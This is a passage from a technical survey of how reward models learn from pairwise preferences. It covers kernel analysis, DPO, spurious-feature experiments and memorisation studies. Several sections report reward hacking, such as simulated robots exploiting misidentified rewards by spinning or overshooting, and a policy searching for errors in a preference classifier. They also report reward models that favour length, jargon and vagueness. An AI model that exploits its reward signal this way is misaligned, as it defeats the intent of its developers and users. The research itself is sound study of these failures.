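Under a squared-error loss on the gaps, single edits reduce the time needed to learn the three-way product from nearly ten times that of a single feature to about three times, because a product of many features changes whenever any of them does. At a weight variance of 4, where each additional feature in the product lowers the eigenvalue by only 13%, single edits even make the three-way product more than twice as fast to learn as a single feature. But with 100 features and a variance of 1, the eigenvalue falls about a hundredfold with each degree, which is too much for the choice of pairs to make up for.

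### One comparison worked out

Take the original chatbot comparison again, in which a long compliant answer to a benign request beats a short refusal. If all scores start at zero and only the output layer learns, every gradient step adds a multiple of the same function, K(x, a′) − K(x, b′). Training therefore changes the scale of the reward but not its shape. Each visible term gets a weight proportional to its eigenvalue, so with the three-bit eigenvalues

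r(x) ∝ 0.379(x₁ + x₃) + 0.122(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃).

The scores, up to that common scale, are:

| Answer | Benign request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Long compliance | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Short compliance | 0 | 0 |
| Long refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Short refusal | −1.00 | −0.51 |

The network scores short compliance and long refusal equally, because the kernel treats all features alike and the compliant response in the only comparison was also the longer one. On harmful requests, the network still scores long compliance above short refusal, but by about half the margin it gives on benign requests. The minimum-degree interpolator, (x₁ + x₃)/2, also scores short compliance and long refusal equally, but its margin is the same on harmful and benign requests. A network of the same kind with 100 features comes close to this, keeping e^(−2/100), or 98%, of its margin when the request becomes harmful and nothing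 else changes.

A second comparison could use a harmful request, with a short refusal beating a long compliant answer. The pair kernel is 4.00 between each comparison and itself and −2.06 between the two, so a step that makes progress on one undoes about half as much on the other. If both comparisons have equal weight, the single-feature terms cancel and the reward becomes proportional to x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. This reward ranks both training pairs correctly, but it gives long refusals and short compliant answers the same score on every request, and will do so until the data include an answer of either kind.

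### What the logistic loss adds

The logistic loss keeps widening the gaps, but ever more slowly. For the single comparison above, the gap g after time t satisfies

e^g + g = 1 + 4.00 · t

at a learning rate of 1. The gap reaches 2 at time 2.1, 4 at time 14 and 8 at time 746. It grows roughly with the logarithm of training time.

The loss also gives more weight to comparisons that the model gets wrong, which matters when one kind of comparison is rare. Suppose only one comparison in ten concerns a harmful request. At first p is 1/2 for every comparison, so the benign ones have the most influence because they are more numerous, and the network learns to prefer compliance even on harmful requests. The gap on harmful requests falls to about −0.5. As the gap on benign requests grows, the benign comparisons have less influence and the harmful gap recovers, but it becomes positive only when the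 benign gap has reached about 2.9. Harmful requests would have to make up more than a third of the comparisons to prevent the initial drop.

After that the proportions matter less and less. Both gaps grow without limit while the benign one stays about 2.2 (the logarithm of 9) larger, so their ratio approaches 1. This is an example of a standard result about the logistic loss. If a model with a fixed kernel can rank every training pair correctly, gradient descent makes its scores grow forever, while their relative sizes approach those of the maximum-margin solution. That solution has the smallest sum of (weight of the term)² / μₖ among all rewards with a gap of at least 1 on every training comparison. Random features models minimise the same sum, but they have to match each target exactly, whereas here a gap can be larger than 1. Only the comparisons that are hardest to satisfy determine the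 final relative sizes of the scores, so adding copies of a comparison doesn't change them.

Real training is unlikely to get near this limit, since it approaches the limit only logarithmically and developers usually fine-tune language models for a limited number of steps. The proportions in the data therefore still matter. Contradictory labels also stop the gap from growing. If 80% of judges prefer A to B and the rest prefer B, the loss on that pair is smallest at a gap of log 4, or about 1.4.

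### Order without distance

Comparisons also change which features a reward model learns fastest at first. With numerical labels, the weight on a term initially grows in proportion to its eigenvalue times its weight in the true reward. With comparisons between independent, uniformly drawn outputs, and judges who never err, a ranking score replaces the true reward in this product. An output's score is the share of other outputs it beats minus the share it loses to.

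For example, let the true reward be 10x₁ + x₂. Its four values are 11, 9, −9 and −11, but the ranking spaces them evenly at 3/4, 1/4, −1/4 and −3/4, which is x₁/2 + x₂/4. The minor feature now has half the weight of the major one instead of a tenth. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model make more mistakes when the gap in reward is small, so their comparisons preserve some information about the distances.

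Comparisons don't record how much better one output is than another, but they need not be much less efficient than numerical labels. Kayal and colleagues prove that, for common kernels, finding a nearly optimal output takes about as many comparisons as labels, up to constant and logarithmic factors. But their algorithm chooses its own comparisons. It repeatedly compares the pair whose result is most uncertain and discards outputs that are unlikely to be the best, so over time it compares outputs that are close in quality. Lopsided comparisons reveal little about the size of the gap in quality. When the gap is 10, a small change in it affects the probability of a preference about 5,500 times less than when the gap is 0. A reward model usually learns from a fixed dataset, to which this guarantee doesn't apply.

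A nonlinear transformation of the reward can also help a network find the features that matter. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer reward network whose inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers. The true reward depends on only one direction in the input space, which the network has to find.

One reward that satisfies their assumptions is −u⁴ + 6u² − 3, where u is the input's position along the hidden direction. It is uncorrelated with u, u² and u³, so at the start of training it is about as hard to find as a product of four features. Ordinary training needs on the order of d³ examples, by the leap rule from earlier. Higuchi and colleagues weight each example by exp(y/β), where y is its label, so that high rewards count more. The training signal y · exp(y/β) expands to y + y²/β plus higher powers of y.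 Because the square of this reward correlates with u², the number of examples needed falls to the order of d.

If the temperature β is too low, a few misleading examples with high labels dominate before the network has found the direction. The lowest safe value provably doesn't grow with d, and β can be lower once the network has found the direction. However, using a low temperature when training a policy on the fitted reward amplifies the reward's errors.

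The theorems assume noisy numerical labels, so they don't cover comparisons. Comparisons might provide a similar shortcut, because the ranking is also a nonlinear transformation of the reward. They would not provide one for a reward with only two values, such as x₁x₂x₃, because the ranking is then a rescaled copy of the reward.

### Margins and connections

According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), how well a reward model ranks new pairs depends partly on the margin, which is the size of the true gap between two outputs. A model still ranks the outputs correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so larger margins leave more room for error.

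The other is how well the comparisons connect the outputs. If judges compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, the data say nothing about A against C. To extend this idea to reward models, Pukdee and colleagues take any two candidate rewards and calculate

(mean squared difference between their gaps on the training comparisons) / (variance of the difference between their scores on test outputs to the same prompt).

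The connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. It is zero if two candidates agree on every training gap but disagree on the test outputs, as x₁ and x₁x₂ do in the chatbot example.

For Boolean outputs, connectivity follows from the visibility rule. If the test outputs are uniform, D is independent of a, and every function is a candidate, the connectivity is 4q for the least visible term. This is 2 for independent pairs but only 4/d for single edits, because each edit tests one of the d features. Single edits therefore speed up learning of high-degree terms relative to low-degree ones, but they need more comparisons to cover all the features.

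The main theorem combines the two properties. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true reward is among the candidates, then with high probability

accuracy ≥ P(true gap is at least k) − C / (k² · connectivity)

for every positive k, where C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. A higher k reduces the second term but also counts fewer pairs in the first.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this with small ReLU networks and 16 outputs whose true scores they knew. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, mostly when data were scarce. They then varied how often the rejected output was a good one. Connectivity and accuracy were both low when the rejected outputs were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good. But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and increasing it helped only when the margins were already large. Zhao gives a practical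 example of the problem with very bad rejected outputs: if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or formatting but not subtle ones about truthfulness.

In a test on real data, Pukdee and colleagues froze a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained a linear reward layer on its representations. They used 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested every model on the same comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback, with labels from a stronger reward model.

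| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety datasets despite smaller margins, which suggests that its better connection to the test data mattered. UltraFeedback had fairly high connectivity and the largest margins, and it did best. But it also had the advantage of matching the test data, and four datasets are too few to separate these explanations. The two safety datasets don't fit the pattern well either, because PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly smaller margins, yet its accuracy was no worse.

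### Scalar rewards and preference classifiers

A preference classifier takes both outputs at once and doesn't have to give each its own score. It can therefore represent preferences that no reward model can. An example with two features per output is

h(a, b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

where a positive value means that a wins. Under this rule (+1, +1) beats (−1, +1), which beats (−1, −1), which beats (+1, −1), which beats (+1, +1). No set of scores can reproduce such a circle.

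A classifier that compares pairs of outputs has more values to learn from the data than a reward model that scores each output separately. Three binary features give 8 possible outputs and 28 pairs. A classifier that reverses its answer when the outputs swap places can assign a separate value to each pair, so it has 28 free values. A reward model has only 7, because adding a constant to all 8 scores doesn't change any comparison. With ten features, the classifier has 523,776 free values and the reward model has 1,023.

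The two designs also generalise differently from a single comparison. Pahikkala, Viljanen and colleagues (2015), in *Spectral Analysis of Symmetric and Anti-Symmetric Pairwise Kernels*, discuss a kernel for preferences that may run in a circle. Up to a constant factor it is

K(a, a′)K(b, b′) − K(a, b′)K(b, a′).

The classifier's kernel multiplies similarities, so a comparison has a large effect on another pair only if both outputs resemble those in the training pair. The reward model's kernel adds similarities, so it is enough for one output to resemble one in the training pair. In the extreme case where K is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for different ones, training on a comparison that A wins against B raises A's reward relative to C's by half as much as relative to B's, but doesn't change the classifier's prediction for A and C.

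Pahikkala and colleagues prove that a classifier can recover some efficiency if it is built so that swapping the outputs reverses its answer. This constraint lowers the kernel's effective dimension, a measure of how many independent quantities must be determined from the data.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) quantifies the benefit of pooling information across pairs. It assumes K outputs, n judgments of every pair, and true preferences that come from scores, and it replaces the logistic function with a straight line to simplify the algebra. One estimator uses each pair's observed win rate separately. The other first computes a score for each output from its comparisons with the other K − 1 outputs. The guaranteed limit on the largest error in any preference probability is larger for the first estimator by a factor of order √K. With 16 outputs, 100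 judgments per pair and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.21 for the first estimator and 0.09 for the second.

Formenti and colleagues conclude that preference classifiers may be easier to exploit, because a language model trained against one can search for its errors. The argument is only suggestive, because it compares upper limits on the errors rather than the errors themselves, and because its first estimator shares no information between pairs, whereas a neural classifier shares information between similar pairs.

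The comparison with learning from labels also assumes that scores can describe the true preferences. When they can't, more data doesn't remove a reward model's error. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then approaches the closest preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the true preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 when they did not.

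They also give a condition under which the Bradley–Terry model is sure to hold: given the prompt, the preferred and rejected answers must be independent of each other. The score of an answer is then

r = log(frequency among preferred answers / frequency among rejected answers).

So even with unlimited data of this kind, the reward measures how typical an answer is of the preferred ones, whatever the reason. Pairs made by editing one answer into another violate the condition, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit such pairs. The single edits that help a network learn high-degree terms may therefore suit a scalar reward less well.

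### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats a multiple of

log(probability of the answer under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

as the answer's score and applies the logistic loss to the gap. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analyse how these gaps grow when only the output layer learns. For answers of one token, the effect of one comparison on another's gap is proportional to the product of three quantities:

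- the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong choice in the first comparison
- the similarity of the two prompts' internal representations
- the overlap between the preferences, which is 2 if both comparisons prefer the same token to the same alternative and 0 if all four tokens differ.

This is the pair kernel again, with a similarity of zero between different tokens.

Im and Li assume that the prompts form tight clusters, two for each concept, such as a personality trait or a political view. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model very probably ranks all its training comparisons correctly after a limited amount of training. They then bound its error on new prompts from the same clusters. More examples per concept shorten the training needed. But the new prompts resemble the old ones, so the theorem doesn't address choices like the one between x₁ and x₁x₂, which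 differ only on a kind of request missing from the training data.

### A missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether spectral bias predicts the rule that a reward model learns. Such a test would calculate the pair kernel before training, use it to predict the scores of outputs on which the candidate rules disagree, and compare those predictions with the trained model's scores. For a small network with random weights and Boolean inputs, the calculation is no harder than the one for the chatbot. If the reward model starts from a language model, pretraining has already shaped its kernel, which no longer treats all features alike. The degree of a term then doesn't determine its eigenvalue, and researchers would have to measure the kernel from the network's gradients.

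## Experiments with a known reward and a spurious feature

Researchers can check what a reward model has learned by writing the true reward themselves as a formula. They label comparisons with the formula, train the model on them, and then test it on cases where the true reward and a spurious feature disagree. The model may rely on the spurious feature because that feature has a lower degree than the correct one, has larger values, or correlates better with the labels.

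### Simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran the first systematic study of this kind. In their Reacher task, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each simulator has a formula for the true reward. In Reacher, the reward is the negative of the distance from the tip to the target, minus a penalty for using the motors.

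The researchers produced runs of varying quality by taking a policy trained on the true reward and making 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its actions random. They used the true reward to label every possible pair of runs. The largest dataset had 52,326 comparisons from 324 runs, and the smaller ones had 7,140 and 780 comparisons. They trained a small reward network, tested it on 1,770 pairs of new runs, and trained a policy on its scores.

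The table shows the results for the largest dataset. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
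| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The reward models scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the problem was in the learned rewards, not the reinforcement learning. Using 67 times as many comparisons as in the smallest dataset raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching.

Many of the reward model's inputs had no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, these distractors made up 8 of the 13 inputs and included the angles and speeds of the joints. The resulting policy did worse as the researchers left more of them in.

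The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. In the training runs, higher speed correlated very slightly with higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Speed correlated with the labels much less than distance did, but it could take far larger values, so it outweighed distance in the learned reward.

In Feeding, the spurious rule used a relevant feature in the wrong way. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, which is never negative. The model instead learned to reward a signed difference in position, so its reward keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, where the two rules agree. The signed difference is a single input, whereas the distance is a nonlinear function of several, so here the model learned the rule of lower degree.

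A scratch requires contact with the right spot, some movement since the last contact, and a limited force. The model didn't learn this combination and instead rewarded the motion of two arm joints and another signed difference. Larger networks and more data didn't help. Adding an input that showed whether a scratch had occurred improved performance sharply. That input reduced the rule from a combination of many inputs to one of degree 1, as the feature z did in the chatbot example.

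The exception was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal has to run. Its true reward is essentially forward speed, which is one of the inputs. With 780 comparisons, the model still scored the worse policy higher, but with 52,326 it scored the good policy far higher. The intended rule was both the simplest and the best correlated with the labels.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

The test pairs came from the same kind of runs as the training pairs. Many compared a competent run with a nearly random one, and almost any feature that correlates with competence ranks such a pair correctly. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for the behaviour with the highest score, including behaviour that no run contained.

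Suppose the true reward is u and the model learns u + 0.1v, where v is an irrelevant feature. If u and v are independent in the data and have the same normal distribution, the model ranks 96.8% of new pairs correctly, about the same as in Reacher. Suppose also that a policy can raise u by at most 3 but can raise v by 100. Raising v by 100 adds 10 to the learned reward, while raising u adds at most 3, so a policy that maximizes the learned reward will raise v if it can't raise both.

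Accuracy isn't a safe way to choose between reward models. Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who sometimes errs when two runs are close in quality, which made about 3% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge, but the resulting policies were far worse. In another experiment, a larger network came closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training runs (a distance of 0.21 against 0.23, where 0 means equivalent rewards). The larger network was further from the true reward on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.71 against 0.60).

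The policy still did badly after the researchers tried the obvious remedy of labeling some of its own runs and retraining. They did this for 50 rounds, adding ten new runs each time.

### Later experiments with comparisons

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses six small grid-world tasks designed around such mistakes. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful runs end with the agent stopping at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but the water also settles when the agent stops anywhere else. The spurious rule is simpler than the true one, because the model can read the ripples directly but has to compare the agent's position with the goal's to recognise success. In the other three tasks, a position or colour marks the goal in 90%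 of training environments, so this spurious feature correlates less well with the labels than the true one does.

On a task with lava to avoid, standard reward learning gave an average return of 8.7 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread was large because some seeds led to the right goal and others to the spurious one. On this task, the architecture and data collection method didn't determine which rule the model learned.

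As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose sorting the runs into a single ranking. The algorithm picks the run whose rank would give the most information about the reward network's weights, and the judge compares it with runs already in the list until its place is found. A sorted list of 100 runs contains 4,950 comparisons, but the judge has to make only several hundred of them. The list also connects every run to every other, which Pukdee and colleagues found to matter for accuracy. On the lava task, the average return rose to 17.7 and the standard deviation fell to 2.0. The method had the highest average on five of the six tasks, but with five seeds the statistical evidence is weak, and the judges made few errors.

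Two newer experiments found similar confusion, one of them in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025). A reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods, and in training the other four always came from one category, such as fruit. On other categories the model often did no better than chance, probably because it had learned to prefer anything that wasn't a fruit. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and the model again seems to have learned the simpler one, which requires looking at only one item.

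Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, studied a simulated robot using images in which an object's colour always matched its size. The preferences depended only on size, and the test swapped the colours. A method that also learned from stated reasons, such as "it picks up the large box", was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines under such shifts. This suggests that the baselines relied partly on colour. Colour and size predicted the labels equally well, so correlation can't explain why the baselines would favour colour over size. Colour may be easier to extract from pixels.

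### Simple features against complex ones

Classification experiments allow a cleaner comparison between features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used one simple feature, whose sign gave the label, and 49 complex ones. As a complex feature increased, the label alternated between the two classes across five or seven bands. Separating the bands takes four or six cuts, and a polynomial that changes sign at every cut must have at least that degree. The paper measures simplicity by the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary, which therefore agrees with polynomial degree here.

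Shuffling a feature's values among the examples and measuring the accuracy again showed which features a network used. When every feature perfectly predicted the label, shuffling all the complex ones left the accuracy unchanged, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones perfectly.

The networks used only the simple feature even when it predicted just 95% of labels and each of the 49 seven-band features predicted all of them. Their accuracy was about 95% on new examples but over 98% on the training data, so they had fitted most of the exceptions without learning any of the seven-band features that explained them.

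Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, got a less extreme result than Shah and colleagues, using Boolean inputs. In one test, the label was a product of ten features, and a product of four other features agreed with it on 90% of examples. The network learned the spurious product first, which delayed learning the true one. But it eventually learned the true rule, even in tests where the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. The network saw new examples at every step, so it couldn't memorise the exceptions, which may explain the difference. Its hidden layer kept the spurious feature even after the network had learned the true one.

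The eigenvalues from earlier show how correlation trades off against degree at the start of training. Let the label f be a product of k features and the spurious feature g a different product of j features. Let ρ be the share of examples on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the inputs are otherwise uniform, each has (1 + ρ·f·g) times its usual probability. Since f² = 1, a kernel method that starts from zero first moves its output in proportion to

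μₖ · f(x) + ρ · μⱼ · g(x).

The network therefore learns the spurious feature faster at first if ρ is greater than μₖ/μⱼ. In the exponential network with 100 features, where μ₂ is about a hundredth of μ₁, a single feature that agrees with the label on 51% of examples is initially learned faster than a product of two features that always agrees with it. In the three-bit network the threshold is 66% agreement, which explains why more than a third of the chatbot's comparisons had to be about harmful requests.

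### Large features against reliable ones

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the scale and reliability of features separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. The features were two hidden numbers embedded in each network's 100 input values. The researchers call a feature's reliability "predictivity" and how easily it can be extracted "availability". They changed availability mainly by multiplying the feature by a constant. For each network, they measured how much more it relied on the larger feature than the best possible classifier would.

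When both features predicted 90% of labels, the networks over-relied on the larger one. They still did so when the larger feature predicted only 85% of labels but was 64 times as large. Neither feature was more complex, so the networks favoured the larger one because of its scale, despite its weaker correlation with the labels. The bias grew with depth and was weak in linear networks, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. An image classifier also over-relied on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable cue. Extractability plays a similar role in pretrained models.

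In Hermann and colleagues' analysis of a wide two-layer ReLU network, the larger feature has the advantage only when its scale times the distance of its class averages from zero exceeds the same product for the other feature. At reliabilities of 85% and 90%, these distances are 1.04 and 1.28 before scaling, so the less reliable feature has to be only 1.24 times as large as the other to have the advantage. The condition does not give the size of the bias.

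The derivation assumes that the data vary little around each class average, and under this assumption linear networks have no bias. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that the assumption matters. They consider data in clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions. If a cluster contains a share π of the data, its centre is at distance L from the origin and the variance within clusters is σ², the kernel's eigenvalue for that direction is σ² + πL². After training to the lowest squared error, a linear network gives the direction a weight of size

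πL / (σ² + πL²).

With L = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With no variance, both get a weight of 1. So when the data are scattered, even a linear network gives more weight to the majority's feature, and longer training doesn't remove the difference. On image datasets such as Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, Lim and colleagues found that the spurious feature predicted the labels less well than the true one but was better aligned with the top eigenfunctions.

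### Average bias and correlation

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) derives how much weight a spurious feature receives when a model is trained on comparisons. The paper analyses DPO with fixed features and a linear score. This amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, so the result also applies to a linear reward model.

Let Δ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, m the average of Δ, and Σ the average of ΔΔᵀ, the table of products of its entries. As long as the gaps in score stay small, training settles at weights θ (measured from the starting model) that satisfy

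Σθ = (2/β) · m,

where β is DPO's scaling constant. With one true feature c and one spurious feature s, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) · (v_c · m_s − w · m_c) / (v_c · v_s − w²).

Here v_c and v_s are the average squared differences in the two features, and w is the average product of the differences. Moya and colleagues identify two sources of spurious weight. Mean bias occurs when preferred answers have more of the spurious feature on average (m_s isn't zero). Leakage occurs when differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in the true one (w isn't zero).

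Suppose the two answers in a pair always differ by +1 or −1 in both quality and length. The preferred answer is the better one in 80% of pairs and the longer one in 65%, so m_c = 0.6 and m_s = 0.3. If the two differences are otherwise independent, w = 0.18, and length gets about 35% as much weight as quality.

But suppose that length correlates with preference only because the better answer is longer in 75% of pairs. Then w = 0.5 and the numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so length gets no weight even though it predicts 65% of preferences. This is consistent with the theorem, by which spurious weight arises "generically" rather than always. Leakage can also make the weight negative. If m_s were 0 and w still 0.5, the model would penalise length.

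In this analysis, which feature contributes most to the score depends only on how the features correlate with the labels and with each other. A feature's scale affects only how fast the model learns it. For example, multiplying length by 10 divides its final weight by 10, so its contribution to the score stays the same.

The formula contains averages over the whole distribution, so more comparisons of the same kind don't remove the spurious weight. They reduce only the error from estimating those averages. The remaining error does harm if the spurious feature stops correlating with quality after deployment.

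Moya and colleagues therefore propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, with the winner chosen at random. Ties increase v_s but add nothing to the totals behind m_s and w. If a share α of the data is ordinary comparisons and t is the average squared spurious difference in the ties, the spurious weight shrinks to at most

α · v_s / (α · v_s + (1 − α) · t)

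of its former size. With one tie for every three ordinary comparisons and t = 5v_s, this is 37.5%.

Simulations with linear models matched the formulas. The researchers then tested nonlinear networks on data in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Accuracy was about 25%, and adding more ordinary training data didn't raise it, but it rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the training data. They also trained a language model to choose between hotels. The true reward depended on price, distance and rating, while features such as building age and lobby size were correlated with that reward in training.

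| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Comparisons and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on this analysis to choose the most useful ties. Somebody still has to recognise that two answers are equally good, which was easy for the hotels because the researchers had written the reward. A discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, considers developers who can judge quality only with a careful but imperfect measure. Ties built with that measure would make the model rely less on cruder cues, but they couldn't correct the measure's own errors.

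## What language reward models pick up from preference data

There is no known formula for the true reward behind real human preferences, so a reward model can't be compared against it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) instead measures which features of an answer the scores depend on, and whether a reward model handles the comparisons it was trained on differently from new ones.

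### Comparisons in and out of training

They trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. For each comparison, they averaged the probability that the models gave to the rater's actual choice, once over the models that had trained on it and once over the models that had not. The difference measures memorisation:

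memorisation = average probability when in training − average probability when held out.

A comparison with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 follows rules that the model can learn from other comparisons. One with averages of 0.95 and 0.30 contradicts those rules, so the model gets it right only by memorizing it.

The study used two datasets. PRISM has 57,900 comparisons by about 1,400 people from 38 countries. In the first turn of a conversation, each person rated up to four answers on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers came from a pool of 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 comparisons by about 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four answers. One language model wrote all four, with instructions to make them differ.

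The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. After three passes through the data, they correctly predicted 63% of held-out choices in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. Accuracy was slightly higher after one pass (65% and 72%), but the researchers trained for longer to study memorisation. A smaller check on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions.

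To find out what makes a comparison easy to predict or necessary to memorise, Verhoeven and colleagues used automatic tools to annotate every answer with 84 features:

- 28 emotions
- 23 conversational acts, such as apologising or giving an opinion
- 16 behaviours, such as complying, refusing or adding a disclaimer
- 9 measures of length and complexity
- 4 levels of politeness
- 3 signs of sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user
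- 1 measure of how human the model makes itself sound.

A small network was trained to predict the two averages and the difference between them (memorisation) from the earlier features and what the datasets record about the raters and answers. It explained 56% of the variation in the in-training average for PRISM and 63% for Community Alignment. The figures were 52% and 38% for the held-out average, and 39% and 33% for memorisation. The last two measures are noisy because each comparison has only five held-out models, which limits how much of their variation any features could explain.

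The table shows the average size of each feature group's contribution to these predictions.

| Feature group | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community Alignment, in training | Community Alignment, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | (one model only) | (one model only) |
| Strength of the rater's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
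| Complying, refusing and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Facts about the rater | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

### Three patterns of memorisation

Verhoeven and colleagues' first finding is that the models memorised the wrong comparisons. When a rater strongly preferred one answer, the models became very confident about that comparison if they had trained on it, but did little better than usual if they had not. Ideally, a reward model would use general rules for the obvious comparisons and memorise only the difficult ones.

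The training method may explain part of this pattern. For PRISM, the loss included the strength of the rater's preference. "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports that the same term helps when answers are clearly different and hurts when they are similar. The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, and the pattern was the same. But there the researchers had to estimate preference strength from how much different people agreed about the same answers. If people disagree about a pair, no model can give a high probability to all their choices, so the in-training average for disputed pairs is bound to be lower.

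The reward models also relied on features of how the dataset was made. In PRISM, the most important was which language model had written the answer. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, so they must have picked up differences in the text. Their average scores ranked the 21 language models much as the raters did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. When a rater preferred an answer from an unpopular language model, the held-out predictions were much worse, while the in-training predictions were only moderately worse. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to each language model's stylistic quirks. However, better language models also write better answers, and the analysis can't separate the effect of style from that of quality.

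In Community Alignment, the models did badly on held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people came from a second round of recruitment, and the researchers conclude that the models memorised a trait of that group. Another possible explanation is that the group's preferences differed from everyone else's.

The third finding most resembles the chatbot example. On held-out PRISM comparisons, the models did better when the preferred answer was longer, more complex or complied with the request, and worse when it was shorter or refused. These features mattered less on the training comparisons, because the models had memorised many of the exceptions. A separate analysis, using features found by an algorithm, gave a similar result. The preferred answers in the most memorised PRISM comparisons were brief, sometimes a single word.

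Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation. But any useful feature, including a legitimate one such as accuracy, might show some of the same pattern. After three passes, the models get most training comparisons right regardless of their features, so the features explain less.

Length also had no consistent effect in Community Alignment. The models did somewhat better on held-out comparisons when the preferred answer had more words, but somewhat worse when it had more sentences. Sycophancy mattered little in either dataset. When only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question, the models did worse, so they had not learned to reward such answers by default.

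These results are all associations. Testing whether a feature itself changes the score requires changing that feature while keeping the rest of the answer the same.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tried to do this for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to 100 questions per feature, once with more of the feature and once with less. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, scored both versions. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required expert knowledge.

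The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people preferred it in only 33.7%. They scored the version with jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The models also favoured the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. They favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, roughly as often as people did, and the sycophantic version less often than people did.

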